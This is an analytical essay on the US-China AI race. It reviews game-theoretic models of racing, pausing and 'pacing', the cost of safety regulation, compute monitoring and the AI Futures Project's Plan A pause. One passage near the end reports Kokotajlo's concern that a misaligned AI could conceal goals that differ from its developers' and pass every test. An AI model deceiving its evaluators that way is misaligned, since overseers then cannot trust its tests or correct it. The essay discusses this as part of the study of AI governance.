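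Different goals could make cooperation easier, because one country's relative gain is the other's relative loss only when both use the same measure. Suppose an agreement improves American software by 3 units and Chinese software by 1, and American robots by 1 and Chinese robots by 3. If the United States judges its position by software and China judges its own by robots, each believes it has gained 2 units on the other.

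Military planners are unlikely to rely on one measure, though, because factories full of robots can make drones and advanced models can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations. A government that accepts their list may try to win all five. But Kahl concludes that the United States should prepare for a long competition while working with China on the risks they share.

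In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI to a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating. They point out that one country's use of an AI model need not prevent another's, since anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models. In their view, the reward for cooperating is partly commercial gain and partly avoiding shared mistakes, such as overestimating a threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict.

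This describes medical or office software well, but not a military advantage, whose value depends on the other side not having it. Even where the absolute gains from cooperation make AI a Stag Hunt, enough concern about rank can turn it into a prisoner's dilemma, as Snidal's work implies for two states. Babic and Wong's comparison therefore shows what the two countries could gain together, but not whether they are willing to pursue it.

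### How much of the lead safety rules would cost

American opponents of AI regulation often say that it would let China win the AI race. In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of regulation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The laws he examined, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report the results. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of his lower figure for training a future model. People at AI companies told him that the total would be closer to 1 per cent after accounting for complexity, staff and delay. Alexander allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

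He also estimated that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each further multiplication of computing power by the same factor buys the same amount of time, his figures imply these losses:

| Change | American advantage in computing power afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2 per cent to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 20 per cent | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
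| Safety rules double training costs | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection that Alexander took from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It assumed much larger chip sales than the United States had made by July 2026, so the actual loss was probably far smaller. Alexander concluded that people who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip exports have their priorities backwards. His comparison is still useful because safety rules would have to be many times more expensive than he thought to matter as much as unrestricted chip sales.

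Some rules might even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and the chip-tracking technology that safety advocates want would make smuggling harder.

The estimate is least useful for rules that work by causing delay. If a law kept every new American model off the market for three months of testing, it could shorten the lead in released models by up to three months, even if the tests cost little. A long pause by the United States alone could erase the lead entirely. Alexander replies that most people who want a pause want China to stop as well, under a treaty with enforcement.

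## Models of an AI race with a shared danger, 2016 to 2026

A treaty that stopped both countries from racing would leave each with a reason to break it, because racing ahead in secret might win a lasting advantage. But it might also cause a disaster that ruined everyone, including the winner. The trade agreement between A and B had no such danger, because a state that cheated on it could hurt only its partner. Researchers have built several formal models of rivals who face both the temptation and the danger.

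### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a model that several later ones extend. It appeared as a report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

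A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The follower can win only if its safety is more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower gets about *s* − 0.3 by undercutting it and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting it win, where *e* is enmity. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the follower gains nothing by undercutting it, which happens at *s* = 0.3/*e*. With the same capabilities, the leader's AI is 60 per cent safe at an enmity of 0.5 and 30 per cent safe at an enmity of 1.

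The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the report's formulas. A higher µ means that capability matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 1 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | Enmity 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

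Less enmity makes the race safer whatever the teams know. The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. With an enmity of 1, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent, because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and one of five teams seldom wins. Snidal had found that each state worries less about a partner's gains when there are more rivals, so adding rivals could make trade easier and still make a technology race more dangerous.

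Two of the assumptions matter a great deal: the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead, and a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the first assumption and make the players two states. In their model, a lead raises a state's chance of winning more when the race is more decisive. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, 73 per cent when it is 10, and over 99 per cent when it is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead is enough to win.

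More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety raises a rival's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities or only their own. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In one set of simulations, shared knowledge was safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

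Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners could not check this and believed they were behind, so they built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the second possibility, because its public launch led the United States to speed up its own delayed satellite project. These cases are good evidence that beliefs about a rival's progress affect how fast a state moves, but weaker evidence about safety, since neither race carried a risk much like the disaster in the model.

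The result most relevant to a receding threat is that when a disaster would do less harm to the two states on average, expected safety falls or stays the same, whatever the states know. How much one state minds disasters also affects how much care the other takes. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

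### Four outcomes for two states

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the worst enemies were indifferent between a disaster and losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the disaster to be much worse than losing. Their subject is superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking. Each of two states either races towards it or pauses, and four quantities determine which choice is better:

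- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the follower. At Δ = 0 they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. (In Grieco's formula, W stood for the partner's gain.)
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is what each state loses in a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. At C = 5 a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
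- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build the system. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's odds.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses takes full precautions and cannot cause a catastrophe, while one that races moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. They chose that figure after reviewing surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10 per cent chance.

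The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows what one of two equal states can expect from each combination of choices when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| C | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, so both pause. When C is 5, each prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is a Stag Hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call a problem of trust. When C is 1, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For equal states, the game becomes a Stag Hunt when C falls below about 8.9 and a prisoner's dilemma when it falls below about 1.6.

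W is 1 in every row, so the states have the same amount to gain and lose from their contest at C = 1 as at C = 10, but at C = 10 the fear of catastrophe outweighs the prize. If both governments slowly became less afraid of uncontrolled AI, they would first need to trust each other to keep a pause they had once kept without trust. Later they would abandon it even if they trusted each other completely. Oye noted that a change in the rewards of cooperation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and a falling C turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

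Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma if winning would be decisive and states put survival first. On these figures, their claim holds for equal rivals as long as C is between 1.6 and 8.9.

A capability gap adds a fourth outcome, in which only the follower races.

| C | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
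|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both pause | Both pause |
| 5 | Trust problem | Both pause |
| 3 | Trust problem | Only the follower races |
| 1 | Both race | Both race |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. It has little to gain from racing, so it pauses even when C is only 3. The follower has a 12 per cent chance if both pause and 38 per cent if it races alone. It starts racing once C drops below about 3.6, and the leader joins at about 1.4. An equal pair could still sustain a pause at C = 2 if they trusted each other, but this pair could not. A gap therefore makes a pause more secure while the danger seems large, but less secure as it seems to shrink.

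In the model, the follower breaks the pause first because the leader usually still wins in the end. During a pause, both states keep pursuing superintelligence but take full precautions, and one of them eventually wins. A pause that let the follower catch up would appeal more to the follower and less to the leader.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

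The formulas express the trade-off between the prize and the danger as the ratio (C + 1)/W. At σ = 0.1, two equal states can sustain a pause if this ratio is at least 2.6, and they pause without needing trust if it is at least 9.9. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the minimum C for a sustainable pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and the minimum for a pause without trust from 8.9 to 5.9. Greater uncertainty also lowers these minimums, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling σ to 0.2 brings them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

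Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite open letters from AI researchers, polls in which about 60 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, the international safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety reporting. It also mixes public fears with governments' fears, and the model depends on governments' fears. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Their affiliation is a reason to check the model's assumptions, though it does not affect the algebra.

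The assumed 15 per cent risk from racing matters as much as C. Progress in alignment would make a catastrophe less likely rather than less severe, but it could similarly make a pause harder to sustain and so lead to more racing. Suppose better techniques cut the risk to 5 per cent while a racing state gained as much speed as before. Two equal states with W = 1 would then need C to be at least 6.8, instead of 1.6, to sustain a pause. At C = 5, they could keep a pause under the 15 per cent risk if they trusted each other, but under the 5 per cent risk each would do better by racing.

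### How much winning is worth

Every figure so far with W = 1 is based on the assumption that the loser of the race gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. Advocates of a race expect that the first country to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all others. Dung is also one of the seven researchers behind the 2026 model.

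Their main argument is that domination may require a large lead, and that large leads are hard to get. If AI develops through many small steps, there may be no single decisive step. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can also act to keep the lead small. It can train its own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers. If it feared domination badly enough, it could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

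Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that self-improving AI might open a large gap before the follower could respond. They reply that a country rushing through such a period would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, and could not then dominate anyone. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a safe victory, but it is a stronger reason to raise estimates of the danger than to lower estimates of the value of winning. The possibility of an attack makes winning less valuable, but it also makes war more likely.

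They present their case as a series of changes to a payoff table. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes by a country's preference but don't measure how strongly it prefers one to another.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
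| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since a payoff of 1 is still better than 0. After the second, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if the rival races. Only the last change produces a Stag Hunt, and it depends on the benefits of working together on safety, verification and enforcement, most of which the two countries would first have to arrange. The argument that winning is worth less than people think therefore weakens the case for racing but doesn't by itself make restraint the better choice.

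Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They also mention that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's domination. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a country would do best to hold back even if its rival raced, as Roussel and colleagues find at C = 10.

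### Racing and pacing over time

The models above allow each side one decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), two rivals can speed up, slow down and respond to each other at any moment. The paper examines when they will choose pacing, the 2026 term for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

In this game, two companies each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. A company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

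A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends all profits. If the companies pace together, they advance along the threshold at speed *g*, but if they race, they advance at speed 1 and move further and further above it.

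In the simplest case the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits grow at the rate α − β if both companies race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Pacing reduces growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) but avoids the hazard, so it is worth more than racing if the hazard exceeds that reduction. With α − β = 0.1, this lower cutoff is 0.05 when *g* is 0.5 and 0.02 when *g* is 0.8. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.05 is roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

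There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, above which a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. A leader that slows down gives up growth in its own profits at the rate (1 − *g*)α, and its rival advances at the same speed either way. If α is 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.15 when *g* is 0.5 and 0.06 when *g* is 0.8.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Safety speed *g* = 0.5 | Safety speed *g* = 0.8 |
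|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Racing only | Racing only |
| 0.03 | Racing only | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
| 0.20 | Pacing only | Pacing only |

In the cells marked "racing or pacing", each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race forever does best by racing too. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same cutoffs apply.

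Two kinds of good news about safety seem to have opposite effects in this table. If the hazard falls from 0.10 to 0.03 while the safety speed *g* stays at 0.5, pacing becomes impossible. If the hazard stays at 0.03 and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes possible. The hazard is the risk a company takes by outrunning safety, so lowering it makes recklessness less risky. The safety speed is how fast a company can go without outrunning safety, so raising it means a company gives up less speed by showing restraint. At 0.8, pacing takes away only a fifth of its maximum speed.

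Faster safety progress also encourages racing by making it less risky, because a racing company then gets ahead of the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the one that discourages racing, as long as each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the one before.

Both kinds of progress might be called alignment research. A method that made an advanced system less likely to cause a disaster, but not fully safe, would lower the hazard and could end a pause. Steady progress in making more capable systems fully safe would raise *g* and help sustain a pause. A sudden breakthrough might lift the threshold far above both companies. They would then race without danger until they reached it, and start pacing there.

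### Secret progress

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A company that races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond.

With the same α and β, *g* at 0.5, and future profits discounted at 20 per cent a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives as about four years at a hazard of 0.10 and about eight months at 0.06. A hazard of 0.06 is above the lower cutoff, so the companies would still be better off pacing, but they would need to see each other's work much sooner. An inspection arrangement that was adequate when the danger seemed greater could fail after a moderate fall in the danger, even if nobody had become better at cheating. Fearon's bargaining model had a similar implication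 for former allies.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their internal models, but Armstrong and colleagues had warned that knowledge of a rival's progress can increase the danger. The conclusions differ because the players can respond to that knowledge in different ways. In a race with a single decision, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking fewer safety precautions. In a continuing race, it can also threaten to race if the rival stops pacing, which requires seeing what the rival is doing.

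The model's players are companies, which limits what it can show about states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not model an attack, an election or a government's fear of domination. In their model, companies lose only their profits in a disaster. If the companies also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Companies can have other reasons to take bad risks. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

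### What the older theory adds

All these models contain a term for the relative gain, and all but one contain a term for the shared danger.

| Model | Relative gain | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity, *e* | The chance of disaster when a team cuts safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Enmity | The chance and the cost of disaster |
| Roussel and colleagues | Winner's advantage, W | Cost C and the 15 per cent risk |
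| Fudenberg and Koh | Harm from a rival's progress, β | The hazard above the safety threshold |

The exception is *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which values a country's security at its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. This is Grieco's formula on another scale, with ψ equal to k/(1 + k), so a k of 2 becomes a ψ of two-thirds. The paper concludes that rivals will cut alignment work to the minimum. But it assumes that fear of defeat comes first, so its formula has no term for a disaster. A country therefore loses by slowing down even when ψ is zero, and the formula cannot show whether a greater danger would change that country's choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, extends a model of the race to include such dangers and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

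W and β both measure harm from a rival's success. Raising W always makes a pause harder to sustain, but raising β while α stays the same lowers Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, because companies that hurt each other more gain less from racing together. As β approaches α, the cutoff approaches zero, and almost any danger is enough to make pacing worthwhile. A higher β makes a secret lead more profitable and the race that follows discovery less profitable. In the four-year example, raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 lengthens the tolerable delay slightly, to about four and a half years.

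A pause differs from the trade agreement that A refused, which would have put B further ahead every year. Two equal rivals that pause together keep their relative position, so even a state that cared only about rank would lose nothing. But rivals concerned about relative gains also fear that the other side is secretly racing, which threatens the pause. If they are unequal, they also quarrel over who benefits from it.

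The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model want only their own profits, and β describes their market. That fits Powell's point that circumstances can make states care about relative gains even when they want only absolute gains. W fits less clearly because Roussel and colleagues include in it both hostility and the speed at which a lead becomes military power. A treaty or a secure nuclear deterrent might reduce that speed without reducing the hostility.

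In all the models, a greater shared danger favours restraint, whatever the parameter values. Those values determine where the boundaries between racing and restraint lie, but nobody has measured W, C or β for any pair of countries. The benefit of knowing a rival's capabilities depends on whether the players can respond, and the effect of a capability gap depends on whether a pause preserves it.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states put the same value on C, and leave different beliefs to later work. Under their formulas, such differences could change the outcome. Suppose two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one puts C at 10 and the other puts it at 1 because it is confident in its own safety work, the confident state races and the other pauses even so. If the more cautious state instead puts C at 5, it would keep a pause with a partner it trusted, but it does better by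 racing against a rival that is sure to race.

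## How a lead in capabilities or alignment can undo a pause

A pause can change the value of a lead even when both sides comply. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, and safety research may go better in one country than in the other. Either change can make a state want to leave an agreement it was glad to sign.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability ranges from an AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's job to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would cross this range in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind.

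The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

In a simplified version, suppose the follower is 100 units behind and is closing the gap at 16.6 units a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would reach the leader's present position in six months. But if the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap shrinks. After six months the follower is still 31 units behind and gaining only 7.5 a month, and it draws level 12 months after the leader stops. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.132 here) and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops (3.9 here).

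In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and catching up again takes 12 months. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it to be consistent with the lead and catch-up time in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The group had judged that the United States led China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. In the simplified version of Gan's model, diffusion's share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

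### The shrinking response window

If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles research capacity, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes work after two years has the same capabilities as on the first day but four times the research capacity. It catches up with the leader, which is still paused, in 5.7 months instead of 12.

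The response window is the time a state has to act after its rival secretly breaks a pause and before the breach becomes decisive. For the leader, Gan measures it as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

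To find out how long an agreement could last, Gan assigns illustrative values to the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for one state | Value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 10% |
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 | 20% |
| Both race | 1.0 | 40% |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 | 20% |

A state that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Complying is worth 2.5, so the state complies if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 per cent, and each state has to pay more for them. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither state will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

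| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race (worth 1.0) than pay for the inspections.

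| Change to the base case | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

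In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so the window is too short from the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring would let even these two countries start an agreement.

All the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and no evidence exists for how much a government values survival or control. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its timing. In the model, a breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. In the base case, the cheating follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after three years as planned and still reaches the most advanced level first.

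The standard of deterrence is low, too. A 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Grieco's "defensive" states might want that success rate below 10 per cent. By Gan's formula, the monitoring needed would reduce each state's payoff by about 5.2 even on the first day, more than twice what cooperation is worth.

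A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it can also give the follower less to gain from a pause. The base case assumes that the two countries would share control of the future equally if they raced. If the leader would instead get 60 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breach, and the agreement lasts 2.9 months. Gan varies the lead and the shares of control separately, so the model does not show which effect on the agreement would be larger.

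Gan's calculations also bear on what happens when a shared danger shrinks. In one version, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a three-year pause carries a 2.3 per cent chance. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, and the follower knows this. After six months, safety research has made a race less deadly and the threat to restart believable, and the agreement is worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In another version, a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little to the two states that it justifies enough monitoring for only a few days. A pause that relies on retaliation therefore needs a danger large enough to justify the monitoring but small enough that a state would still retaliate.

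### Plan A's five-year pause

The longest detailed proposal for a pause is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction and describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under joint supervision, pause in 2035 when it matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

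A five-year pause is about three times as long as Gan's base case allows. Extending Gan's equations to the end of that pause gives a response window of little more than a month, so monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the base figure. The comparison is rough because Gan's countries stop at the start of the 18-month climb, while Plan A's stop at the end.

Gan also lets the cheating country use all its chips, whereas Plan A would leave it very few. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both could inspect. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than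 a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan's equations suggest how much this would help. If four times the computing power doubles the pace of research, a country left with 1.5 per cent of its chips keeps about 12 per cent of its research capacity. Research capacity takes three years to grow about eightfold, so a country that could hide only 1.5 per cent of its chips would be set back three years. The base case would then last until about month 55, almost the whole of Plan A's pause, even if the hidden stock grew as fast as the declared one. This depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips and noticing at once if a country misuses the declared ones.

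Those inspections may be affordable. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, governments could verify work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 per cent more, according to the summary accompanying *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recorded in July 2026.

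A country could also abandon the agreement openly and use its declared chips to race. *Plan A*, an essay on further work the proposal needs, attributes this criticism to the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the idle computing power "dry tinder". Kokotajlo accepts that a race after a failed deal could begin with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as a race before the deal. His group's remedy is to destroy the chips installed since the deal. Each country would either hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres or build its own new data centres where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. In Powell's terms, this makes a conflict more damaging for both sides, so a gap in capabilities is less dangerous while the agreement lasts.

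Relative gains matter throughout the plan. Alexander thinks China would accept it partly because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would lose its lead. He also considers a case in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. Both countries would become extremely rich, but within ten years the American economy would have grown nine times as much as the Chinese one, and the United States could crush China. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

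### When one side believes its AI is safe

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which it says could take decades. Two rival governments, A and B, may well not reach that confidence at the same time. If A comes to believe that it has solved alignment and B has not, A has less to fear from its own AI but as much to gain from resuming as before. B then faces a rival that may be about to dominate it and may also be wrong about having solved alignment.

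Suppose that, in Roussel and colleagues' model of two equal states, A believes its new techniques have cut its risk of causing a catastrophe, if it races and wins, from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, while B's risk stays at 15 per cent. The table uses the model's formulas, with the harm from a catastrophe (C) set at 5 and the winner's advantage (W) at 1.

| | Value to A | Value to B | Chance of catastrophe |
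|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A resumes alone and is right about its AI | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| A resumes alone and its AI is no safer than before | 0.08 | −0.43 | 12% |

Resuming is worth as much to A as the pause once A is only 61 per cent confident that it is right. At that confidence, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent, and B shares this risk without having agreed to it.

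Even if A is right that its AI is safe, B probably loses the contest, though it avoids a catastrophe. B therefore has a motive to dispute A's safety claims whether or not it believes them, and A has a motive to accept weak evidence for them. An outsider can't learn much about whether the AI is safe from either government's opinion.

Tests may not settle the matter either. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an intelligent, misaligned AI might realise that its goals differed from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needed to. A could then honestly report that its AI had passed every test, and B could still reasonably worry.

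Whether A should keep the pause for its own protection depends on how B would respond if A resumed. With C = 5, B would get 0.14 by staying in the pause and only 0.03 by racing with its unsafe AI, so B would not retaliate and A gains no safety by holding back. With C = 3, B would get 0.16 by staying in the pause and 0.19 by racing, so it would race. A would then compete against an AI with a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and would expect only 0.26, compared with 0.50 from keeping the pause. In these examples, B starts to retaliate when C falls below about 3.4. A rival that greatly fears a catastrophe is therefore less able to hold A to the agreement than one that fears it somewhat less.

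If B has already broken the pause, restraint won't protect A from B's mistakes, but winning the race might, if A could use its safe AI to stop B's from doing harm. Gan's results depend heavily on this assumption. After a two-year mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first country to reach the most advanced level can end the danger from both programmes, and 79 per cent if each programme remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself. But ending the danger from B's programme would probably mean interfering with it, and B could hardly distinguish that from the domination it feared.

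Plan A would prevent either country from resuming on its own judgement. The two governments would raise the permitted level of capability together, and if alignment remained unsolved, they could extend the pause indefinitely. Requiring joint decisions would protect country B from country A's overconfidence, but it would also give B a veto. B could use that veto to prevent A from winning, even if B privately accepted that A's AI was safe.

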